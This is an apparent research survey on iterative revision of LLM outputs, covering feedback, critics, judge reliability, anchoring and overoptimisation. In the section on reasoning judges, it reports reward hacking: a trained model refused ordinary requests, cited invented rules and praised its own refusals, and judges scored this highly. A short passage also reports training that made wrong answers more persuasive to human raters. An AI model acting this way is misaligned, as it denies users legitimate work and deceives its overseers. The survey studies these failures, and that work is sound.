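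DeepSeek-R1's first unguided revision fell short of the break-even ratio. Before it, 45.3% of the model's responses were correct. These percentages seem to count checklist items, since only 8.1% of whole answers passed. The revision repaired 1.4% of all items and spoiled 2.6%, so $f$ was about 2.6% and $b$ about 5.7%. That makes $f/b$ 0.45, and breaking even required 0.83. The next revision spoiled 43% of the right items and repaired only 14% of the wrong ones, which lowered the share that were right to 33%. The pass rate for whole answers barely moved, so most of the spoiled items must have been in answers that had already failed at least one item.

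DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning was about 70% shorter in later rounds than in the first. By the third turn of one example, the model mainly confirmed that its existing answer was consistent and complete instead of looking for another way to solve the problem. A larger reasoning budget raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in every round but didn't increase the gain from revising.

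Most models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, although the great majority of their answers still failed. Models that continued longer tended to have lower pass rates. (The paper reports this as an $R^2$ of −0.477, which is probably a correlation coefficient, since a squared correlation can't be negative.) This doesn't mean that continuing did harm, because commercial reasoning models tended to stop earlier than open ones and also wrote better first answers.

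The effect of unguided revision varied by field. In science, technology and mathematics, scores changed by −1.2 to +2.5 points. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while GPT-5 revised poorly in law and better in mathematics. Law makes up 14% of the benchmark, or about 140 problems, so the largest gain is about 11 more passing answers. That gain could reflect a real strength in checking legal essays for missing issues, but with 34 models and 11 fields, a few large differences would appear by chance.

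### Exact feedback and wrong-sized edits

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, were among the newest models in that comparison. Jiang and colleagues tested newer ones with feedback that was always complete and correct. A program checked each draft against simple constraints and reported every violation. One set of tasks required an exact number of words and certain fixed phrases, and the program reported the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. Other tasks required particular words in particular positions, or required a set number of sentences while forbidding certain words or limiting sentence length.

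Each of 19 models attempted 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions per task. The loop stopped at the first draft that met every constraint, so allowing more rounds could increase the number of tasks solved but not reduce it.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
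| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The best models almost always succeeded, so exact feedback was enough for them on tasks this simple. Many others failed most of the length tasks even though the program's feedback specified exactly how many words to add or remove.

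Differences in the first drafts don't explain the gaps. Jiang and colleagues gave several models the same 240 drafts to revise. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the three models it was paired with, and it did better with their drafts than with its own.

To see what went wrong, they varied only the target length for a fixed draft and measured how many words each of ten open models added or removed in one revision. If a draft has $W$ words and the target is $N$, the right change is $N-W$. Qwen3 32B often removed too many words when shortening a text and added too few when lengthening one. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for any request between removing 10 words and adding 20. Each model's pattern was similar on a second set of texts, so the errors were more systematic than random. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did not consistently get closer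 to the right change.

Models also often repeated an earlier draft word for word, and once they did, they were much less likely to succeed. Deleting the earlier conversation from the prompt changed how often models stopped repeating drafts, but it didn't reliably raise the final success rate.

Counting words is an unusual skill, so a poor result on it is weak evidence of whether a model can act on a remark such as "explain this step". *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools under many restrictions, is closer to practical work. Its checking module gives detailed feedback when a model breaks a rule. After this feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. Reasoning at length before responding helped some models and made others worse.

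A successful revision therefore requires both useful information and a model that can act on it. In a weak model, $f$ can stay close to zero even when the feedback is correct.

### Judging a critique by the edits that follow

When no program can check an answer, the information has to come from a critic. Developers often train critics by having them compare two answers, explain the comparison and choose the better one, with a reward for choosing correctly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that with only two options, a critic can easily choose correctly for bad reasons, in which case the training reinforces a bad critique.

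Their training data contained 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, taken from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 with only a record of the better answer. From the human critiques, one model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair of answers should make. Another model checked the critic's text against the list. If the critique covers $m$ points correctly, misses $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

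$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that covers three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 0.75, so a false criticism lowers the score more than an omission does. The score counts only when the critic also chooses the right answer.

To test the result, Li and colleagues gave the critiques to two editors, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, which had not been trained for this purpose. The editors revised answers to programming problems, mathematics problems and open-ended requests. Both editors made larger gains with critiques from the new method than with those from critics trained in other ways, and the new critiques weren't noticeably longer.

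The programming results are especially useful here because they come from HumanEval+, a benchmark that runs the edited code against tests. A vague or flattering critique won't make a broken program pass. The open-ended results are weaker evidence because GPT-5.5 judged them, and such a critique might raise the score an LLM judge gives.

Even the new critics often gave bad reasons for correct choices. When the 12-billion-parameter version chose correctly, GPT-5.5 judged its critique unreliable 17% of the time. Without the reward for covering the right points, the figure was 26%.

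### A blind test with finance professionals

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked people to judge revisions that drew on expert feedback. They first collected 3,853 critiques from 411 business professionals with experience in finance, strategy or corporate analysis. Each professional saw three chatbot answers to a question about a listed company, chose the best one, and explained what was good about it and what would improve it.

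A language model then revised the answers in two ways, one using a summary of the written critiques and the other using only the votes. With only the votes, the model saw the winning answer and the two losing ones, and had to infer what made the winner better and what it still lacked.

For the final test, Ling and colleagues chose the 50 questions where the experts had agreed most. Another 100 professionals rated the original winner and its two revisions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. They produced 500 sets of ratings, about ten per question.

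| Version | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Questions on which it had the highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 7 | 2.09 | 18 |
| Revised with critiques | 7.33 | 8 | 1.84 | 22 |
| Revised with votes only | 7.29 | 8 | 1.88 | 10 |

An analysis of variance found a difference between the three versions ($F(2,998)=9.62$, $p=0.0001$). Pairwise tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, showed that both revisions were rated better than the original ($p\leq 0.0012$) and did not differ reliably from each other ($p=0.70$). The tests treated the 500 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied five of them and each question received about ten. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than these values suggest.

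The average gain was just under half a point, and the original had the highest mean on 18 of the 50 questions. Some of those 18 results reflect noise in the ratings, but they fit the expectation that revision can harm a good draft, since these drafts were already the experts' favorites.

Written critiques contain far more information than votes, but revisions based on them had no measurable advantage in average rating, which doesn't fit the conditional view well. The critiques may have helped in ways the average doesn't show. Critique-based revisions were better organized and more specific to finance, while vote-based revisions were better at removing irrelevant material and in one case cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478. Ling and colleagues did not test a revision with no human input, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain from either kind of revision came from the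 experts.

It also can't show that the revised answers were more accurate. The raters judged how useful and well written the answers were, and Ling and colleagues warn that revision can introduce invented facts.

### Why a correlation of −0.90 is less impressive than it looks

Across questions, Ling and colleagues found a correlation of −0.90 between the original's average rating and the gain from revision. The weakest originals gained up to 4 points, those rated around 7 or 8 changed little, and those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. This seems to strongly support revising only weak drafts.

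Some of that correlation would appear even if revision helped every answer equally. If an answer happens to get harsh raters, its average rating will be too low, so it counts as a weak original. Its measured gain will also be too large, because the gain is the revision's rating minus that same low rating. Lenient raters have the opposite effect.

Let $\sigma_T$ be the spread in the true quality of the originals, and let $\sigma_e$ be the typical error in an average rating. If revision adds the same amount to every answer, and the errors for the original and the revision are independent and equally large, the correlation between the original's rating and the gain is

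$$-\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{2\left(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2\right)}}$$

This gives −0.50 when the originals differ in quality by as much as the errors. It gives −0.71 when they don't differ at all.

Individual ratings of the originals in this study had a standard deviation of 2.09, so the average of ten ratings has an error of up to about 0.66 points, which is more than the average gain. Noise could have produced a large part of the correlation, though probably not all of it, since −0.90 is well beyond −0.71. The rating scale also has a ceiling, so an answer that already averages 9.5 can gain at most half a point but can lose much more.

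A fairer test would use half of the raters to decide which originals were weak and the other half to measure the gains. An unlucky rating from the first half would then not affect the measured gain.

### Why later rounds add less

If $f$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, the share of good answers moves towards

$$a^*=\frac{f}{f+b}$$

and each round closes a fraction $f+b$ of the remaining distance. For the editor that repairs 30% of bad drafts and spoils 10% of good ones, the limit is 75%. Starting from 50%, the share would rise to 60%, 66% and then 69.6%. Starting from 80%, it would fall towards the same 75%. Returns diminish even though the editor works equally well in every round.

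Two studies from 2026 measured gains by round, one with a judge's feedback and one with feedback from running tasks. In *PAIR-SAFE*, Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had a model give support in simulated counseling conversations. A second model judged each reply by a clinical rubric for motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. If a reply fell short, the judge explained why and the first model rewrote it.

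Peng, Zhang and colleagues (*Write, Execute, Refine*, 2026) revised the written instructions that guide a tool-using agent, not the agent's answers. The agent attempted practice tasks with the instructions, and a program checked whether it had succeeded. An editor model with 4 billion parameters then read the records of both successes and failures and rewrote the instructions. The scores come from separate test tasks.

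| Revision rounds | Judge feedback: conversations that met the quality threshold | Execution feedback: test tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 75.3% |
| 4 | 87.8% | Not tested |

The gains shrank in later rounds in both studies. Kim and colleagues write that most of the improvement came in the first round, but their figures put that round at 44% of the total and the first two together at 79%. Revision with the judge's feedback fixed 27% of the failing conversations in round one, 29% of the remainder in round two, then 17% and 9% in the next two rounds. The gains declined faster than they would have at a constant repair rate, evidently because the conversations left at the end were harder to fix.

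With execution feedback, the second round helped more than the first, and the third lowered the score by 1.3 points. That is about two of the 150 test tasks, too few to show that a third revision does harm. The columns also measure different things. The execution score came from new tasks and could rise or fall. The clinical score was a cumulative pass rate, which could not fall, and the judge that decided which conversations passed also guided the rewrites.

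Execution feedback didn't help every editor. When the same 4-billion-parameter model revised the instructions using the same records, but before its special training, the agent's success rate fell from 67.3% with the original instructions to 66.6%. On a second benchmark, it fell from 47.7% to 40.4%. This agrees with the word-count experiments, where correct feedback did little to help models that couldn't act on it.

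The counseling study also tested how much a judge's rubric matters. A judge with general instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy asked for revisions to 0.39% of replies and hardly changed the conversations, while the judge with the clinical rubric asked for revisions to 32.67%. The clinical rubric supplied information that the writer and the general judge apparently hadn't used.

Human raters mostly agreed that the replies had improved. Sixty mental health professionals rated replies from before or after revision, and the revised ones scored significantly higher on six of seven qualities, including safety, empathy and readability. A clinician on the research team compared 48 pairs and judged that revision had improved 30 replies, left 8 unchanged and made 10 worse. Some of those 10 had replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which gave the client less chance to talk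 about their own reasons for changing. The rubric discourages asking too many questions, and in one test the judge's revisions roughly halved the number of questions, from 0.47 to 0.24 per turn.

Revision sometimes keeps helping in later rounds. *TileBench* (2026) measures how fast model-written code runs on graphics processors and checks that its output is correct. On one operation, GPT-5.5's code reached its best speedup, 2.64 times, in the eighth revision. In another programming language, its first version failed the check and a later one reached a speedup of only 0.76, but the ninth revision reached 2.45. Claude Opus 4.7's code in that second language stayed near 0.43 throughout. These are single runs on one operation, so they can't establish how often late gains occur, but they show that a large improvement can follow several disappointing rounds when every attempt produces a new measurement.

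## Whether reward models and human readers agree about revised text

A program can measure how fast code runs after each revision, but not whether an essay or a piece of advice has improved. To judge that kind of text, developers usually rely on a reward model or LLM judge because it agrees with people about ordinary pairs of answers. Supporters of revision argue that the judge should therefore usually be right when it compares a draft with its revision. Sceptics reply that ordinary pairs are the wrong test, because revision tends to change the features that judges overrate.

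A simple model helps to separate the two arguments. Suppose the gap between two scores equals the gap in quality plus an error, and both follow normal distributions centered on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The judge then picks the better answer with probability

$$P=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_e}$$

This gives 75% when the two standard deviations are equal. A draft and its revision often differ less in quality than answers from two different models. If the typical quality gap halves and the errors stay the same size, the judge is right only 65% of the time. But a draft and its revision share most of their text, so the errors may shrink too, leaving the judge about as accurate as before.

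Sceptics object that the judge's errors may all favour the same side. Suppose a judge overrates long answers. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the bias looks like random error and the judge can still be right 75% of the time. But if an editor lengthens every answer, the bias favours the revision every time. If the quality differences and the judge's random errors have the same standard deviation, and the bias equals one standard deviation, the judge will prefer the revision 76% of the time even when revisions are no better than drafts on average.

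### Agreement on ordinary answers

*DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models' choices with those of people who had picked a clear winner between two answers. The table shows how often each model chose the same answer as the person. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
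| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The public model's coding result has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The comparison also leaves out ties, which made up almost half the results in the human check for HelpSteer3.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. In most of its six domains, the judge has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model averaged 84.1% in mid-2025. Among general-purpose models acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 76.5%.

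Accuracy varied widely between domains. The best reward model picked out the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time, but it recognized which answer had followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", only 66.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9% on precise instructions. This suggests that reward models may struggle to judge revisions, because a decent draft is rarely off topic and its revision often differs only in details.

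*RewardBench 2* mostly tests whether judges recognize correct answers, not whether their preferences match people's. Malik and colleagues chose this design partly because preferences are subjective. A high score is therefore good evidence that a judge can spot errors, but weak evidence that it can tell whether readers would prefer a warmer or shorter version.

### Whether agreement predicts results when a system uses the judge

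Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict how well they work in practice. One language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models was used to select the best answer. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated strongly with the quality of the selected answers ($r=0.87$). This is encouraging for revision systems that generate several edits and return the highest-scoring one.

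The benchmark was less useful for predicting training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced little or no improvement because they came from a different model family than the model being trained.

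Other studies have found both stronger and weaker relationships between reward models' benchmark scores and their results in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results in training. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) found a correlation of 0.981 between judges' accuracy on its benchmark and success on web tasks in which the judge guided a search through possible actions. But it tested only five judges, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, and a benchmark can rank such a mixed group correctly and still fail to separate two good judges.

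Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to provide the gold reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their explanation is that the effect of an error depends on which answers the language model is likely to write. Suppose a reward model overrates answers written as sonnets. This does almost no harm if the language model never writes sonnets, but it could do a lot if the model often does. Some errors even help. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can stop the language model from settling on it before finding a better one.

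Shang and colleagues also tried a measure of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the overrated answer still scores below the language model's average, since training is unlikely to favor that answer. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still weak.

The same reasoning suggests a problem for revision. A critique can lead an editor to write text that the original writer almost never would. If a judge scores such text wrongly, the errors would hardly matter for first drafts and would rarely show up in a benchmark of ordinary answers, but they could matter a lot for revisions.

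### Length, style and authorship

Revised answers are often longer, so a bias toward length could explain many gains in score. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine language models answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness. Three trained people also scored each answer. The models gave longer answers higher scores, but this effect practically disappeared once the analysis accounted for the human scores, which means people favored longer answers about as much as the models did.

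This is a point in the judges' favor, but nobody had lengthened these answers to raise a score. In the TPO experiments, adjusting for length removed most of Llama Instruct's gain on AlpacaEval. Some of the lost gain may have come from useful detail, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier work that found biases toward style and apparent authority in both model judges and people. An AI editor could therefore get higher ratings from both by making an answer sound more confident, without improving its content.

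To measure self-preference, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had to allow for the possibility that a model's own answers really were better. In slightly simplified form, they modeled the score that judge $j$ gives an answer as

$$\text{score}=\alpha_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}]+\lambda_j\,[\text{same family}]+\text{error}$$

where $S$ is the average human score and each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma_j$ is the bonus that a judge gives its own answers, and $\lambda_j$ is the bonus for answers by related models. If $\alpha_j$ is 0, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, an answer that people rate 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

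The real bonuses were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Most models' average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a typical bonus of around 0.02 is enough to change which of two strong models ranks higher. GPT and Claude judges also favored answers from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

A fixed bonus for text from the judge's own model family doesn't affect the comparison in self-revision, because the same model wrote both versions. It favors the revision when the editor comes from the judge's family and the writer doesn't. A fixed bonus can't explain why the models in *Pride and Prejudice* overrated their own translations more after each round of revision.

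### Anchoring on earlier scores

Many revision loops leave the previous score in the judge's prompt. People tend to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested eight LLM judges for the same tendency.

The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was random but always below 4, since a text that had passed wouldn't come back for revision. The table compares this condition with one in which the prompt came without these details.

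| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The score changes were statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. For the two largest Llama models, the changes in acceptance could be noise.

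In a more detailed test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave the text an average score of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an attempt number and a low earlier score. Earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect, so the exact score may matter less than the indication that the text had failed before.

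This bias works against revision because it lowers the scores of texts that have already failed once. But the essay judge that saw earlier rounds scored the rewrites too high. Seeing earlier rounds can therefore raise or lower a judge's scores, depending on what those rounds contain.

Anchoring can also preserve mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 business messages that another model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the mistakes when it didn't see the earlier label, but only 11.3% when it did. In a revision loop, a false criticism from the first round could survive later rounds in the same way.

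A warning to ignore the earlier information had mixed results. The warning removed GPT-4.1's average loss of accuracy on a separate set of messages that the first model had classified correctly. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the warning with numerical scores on only one summary, and the downward shift remained. Leaving the earlier scores out of the prompt avoids the problem more reliably.

### Whether models resist correct fixes to their own drafts

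A model that favors its own writing might also leave it unchanged when asked to revise it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tests this with instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word or writing in capital letters.

Four mid-sized models wrote the drafts. When a draft broke an instruction, the experiment produced one small edit that, according to the program, fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation and without being told which model had written the draft. Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

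Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the correct fixes, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the experiment found no sign that models are more likely to reject fixes to their own drafts. Taken at face value, the interval rules out an increase of more than 2.7 points. Guey and Bougault more cautiously say that the experiment can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

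Their caution makes sense because the comparison depended heavily on which other model judged each draft. The four writer models each rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of fixes to their own drafts, while the comparison models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Comparison models that rejected many fixes could have hidden some of the writers' resistance to changes in their own drafts.

In 38 of 39 rejections, the writer's stated reason was a flaw in the fix rather than a preference for its original, so the reasons also don't suggest stubbornness. One writer's reason was that an edit had added the required name to a limerick but ruined the rhyme scheme. The program checked only the listed instructions, so some of these objections may have been right.

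The experiment is some evidence against the idea that self-revision fails because models resist changing their drafts. If a model accepts about 85% of correct fixes, a bigger obstacle may be finding those fixes, as the results without feedback in *RefineBench* suggest. But Guey and Bougault didn't test the strongest models or edits to style and argument, where a model's preference for its own text could matter more.

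### Whether a stronger judge closes the gap

Stronger judges usually agree with people more often, but like the critics in *EnGRICH*, they can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques people wrote for HelpSteer3. When a judge's verdict matched people's choice, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialized 7-billion-parameter judge. Some of the flawed critiques contained errors, while others listed minor complaints and missed the main fault.

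These figures are approximate because Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparisons, including those involving its own critiques. In a check on 49 examples, it was right 80 to 94% of the time, depending on the method. Still, a flawed critique matters more in revision than in ranking, because an editor will act on it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges are more reliable if they reason before giving a score. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. They then used each small judge to train language models with reinforcement learning, and had the gold judge score the trained models' answers.

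The table shows how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge before this training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of training with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
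| 8B, reasoned without learning from the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High gold scores |

A judge's agreement on ordinary answers was almost useless for predicting how models trained with it would score with the gold judge. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the language models trained with it learned to earn high scores from it while scoring poorly with the gold judge. The 4B judge had the lowest agreement, yet the models trained with it scored well with the gold judge.

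Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B judge. The model consistently refused ordinary requests, cited invented rules against them, and added text declaring that the refusal was correct. The gold judge gave these answers high scores. It still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn about it.

The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, which uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers, the 8B model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Another version, trained with a pairwise judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Those scores include an adjustment for style, which evidently didn't stop the trick from working.

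No humans graded these answers, but someone who asked for an essay would not be happy with an invented rule against writing one. The experiment therefore shows that a higher score from a stronger, separate judge isn't always evidence of better answers.

The result applies less directly to a revision loop that runs for a few rounds. The language models trained for up to 1,200 steps, and their gold scores rose slowly until some point between steps 700 and 1,000, when they seem to have found effective tricks. A model has far fewer chances to find one in four rewrites. An editor trained against a judge, like the one in HelpSteer3, is under pressure more similar to what those language models faced. Newer judges may catch this particular trick, though an 8B model found it despite much larger judges.

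### How good a standard human ratings are

All these comparisons treat people's choices as the standard, but people disagree with one another. The three raters in *Play Favorites* had an average alpha of 28 on the scale used above, and 47 for helpfulness and completeness. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but most answers got high scores, so they would often have agreed by chance. The models' scores agreed most with people's scores on the qualities where people agreed most with each other.

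Disagreement between people limits how often a judge can agree with them. If people picked the better of two answers 85% of the time, even a perfect judge would match a given person's choice only 85% of the time. If people's mistakes were also independent of each other, two people would agree 74.5% of the time, which is about how often the proprietary reward model in *DualEval* agreed with people on general prompts. Under these assumptions, that model would also pick the better answer about 85% of the time if its mistakes were independent of people's.

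The calculation gives a different result if people and the judge make the same mistakes. If both overrate confident answers, they will agree more often without either being more accurate. A high agreement rate can therefore reflect a shared weakness, which revision would exploit in both.

Some disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes. One reader may want the wine stain advice in a single sentence, while another may want to know why hot water is a problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models against personal preferences, and its scores predicted the results of best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning better than other benchmarks did. Revising an answer to suit an average reader can make it worse for the person who asked.

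Expertise matters too, but how much depends on the task. In *Play Favorites*, a more experienced team also rated 210 of the answers, and the ordinary raters matched them 91% of the time on average. The ordinary raters had training and detailed guidelines, so untrained readers might not do as well. Experts and other readers are likely to differ more when judging an answer takes knowledge that most readers lack, as it did in the counseling study.

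People are also prone to anchoring. In an experiment that Kapetanovic and colleagues describe, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. A rater who sees an earlier score, or knows which version is the revision, may judge the text differently for that reason alone.

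A bigger problem is that training can teach a model to be persuasive rather than correct. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. Zhou found the same pattern with a machine judge, so replacing the judge with people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Human raters may prefer a fluent revision that contains a false claim if they lack the time or means to check it. Human ratings are therefore a better standard when raters can check factual answers against sources and run any code.

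## How much optimisation an imperfect judge can withstand

A process that searches hard for high scores can find poor outputs that the judge overrates, even if the judge usually agrees with people. Researchers call this search optimisation, and call it overoptimisation once raising the score further lowers true quality.

Most of the evidence comes from best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n separate answers and a judge picks the highest-scoring one. The same results may apply to a revision loop that uses a judge, since it also searches for high-scoring answers.

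### Why quality lags behind the score

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the best-scoring of 16 answers then scores about 2.5, of which about 1.25 is quality and the rest is error.

The variances of quality and error add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, and the best of 16 is on average 1.77 times that above the mean. Quality and error each contribute half. More generally, Gao and colleagues prove that for an answer with score $s$,

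$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid \text{score}=s]=s\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the errors had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain in score would be real.

In this model, average quality stays at half the average score however high the score goes, so more search always helps. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 raises the average score from 2.5 to 4.6 and the average quality from 1.25 to 2.3. The scores overstate how good the answers are, but the answers still improve.

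*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes successive versions of a chatbot, reports a similar lag. For versions 2 to 7, the reward model predicted that each new version would win 53.6 to 57.6% of comparisons with the previous one, but human evaluators preferred the new version only 50.2 to 52.5% of the time. The chatbot then got worse at version 12, apparently because reinforcement learning had overfitted the reward model. Independent, normally distributed errors can explain the lag, but they can't explain this decline.

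### What can make quality fall

The size of a judge's errors matters less than which answers they favor. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge overrating every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm.

One danger is that a few errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose quality is normal with standard deviation 1, but errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About one error in 7,000 exceeds 20, while fewer than one answer in $10^{23}$ exceeds even 10 in quality. An answer that scores 20 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one with a huge error.

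Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error $X$ is independent of quality $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\geq t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the required score $t$ rises, average quality eventually returns to where it started. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

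Errors that are independent of quality can't push average quality below its starting level, however heavy their tail. For any given error, a better answer gets a higher score, so selection never favors worse answers. Quality can fall below that level only if the errors depend on it. The compliment and repeated advice in the wine stain answer, for example, earn points but annoy readers, so searching for answers with such errors leads to worse answers.

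The gains can also disappear when the size of the judge's errors depends on the quality of the answer. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores still go to middling answers, because middling answers with large positive errors are far more common than exceptional answers.

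Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models to find out which kind of error real reward models make. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 pieces of text generated by Llama 7B-chat, and its scores looked roughly normally distributed. For random text, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing above 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output.

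Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality better explains the falls others have measured. But they tested only two reward models, and a more powerful search might have found higher scores.

### What Gao and colleagues measured

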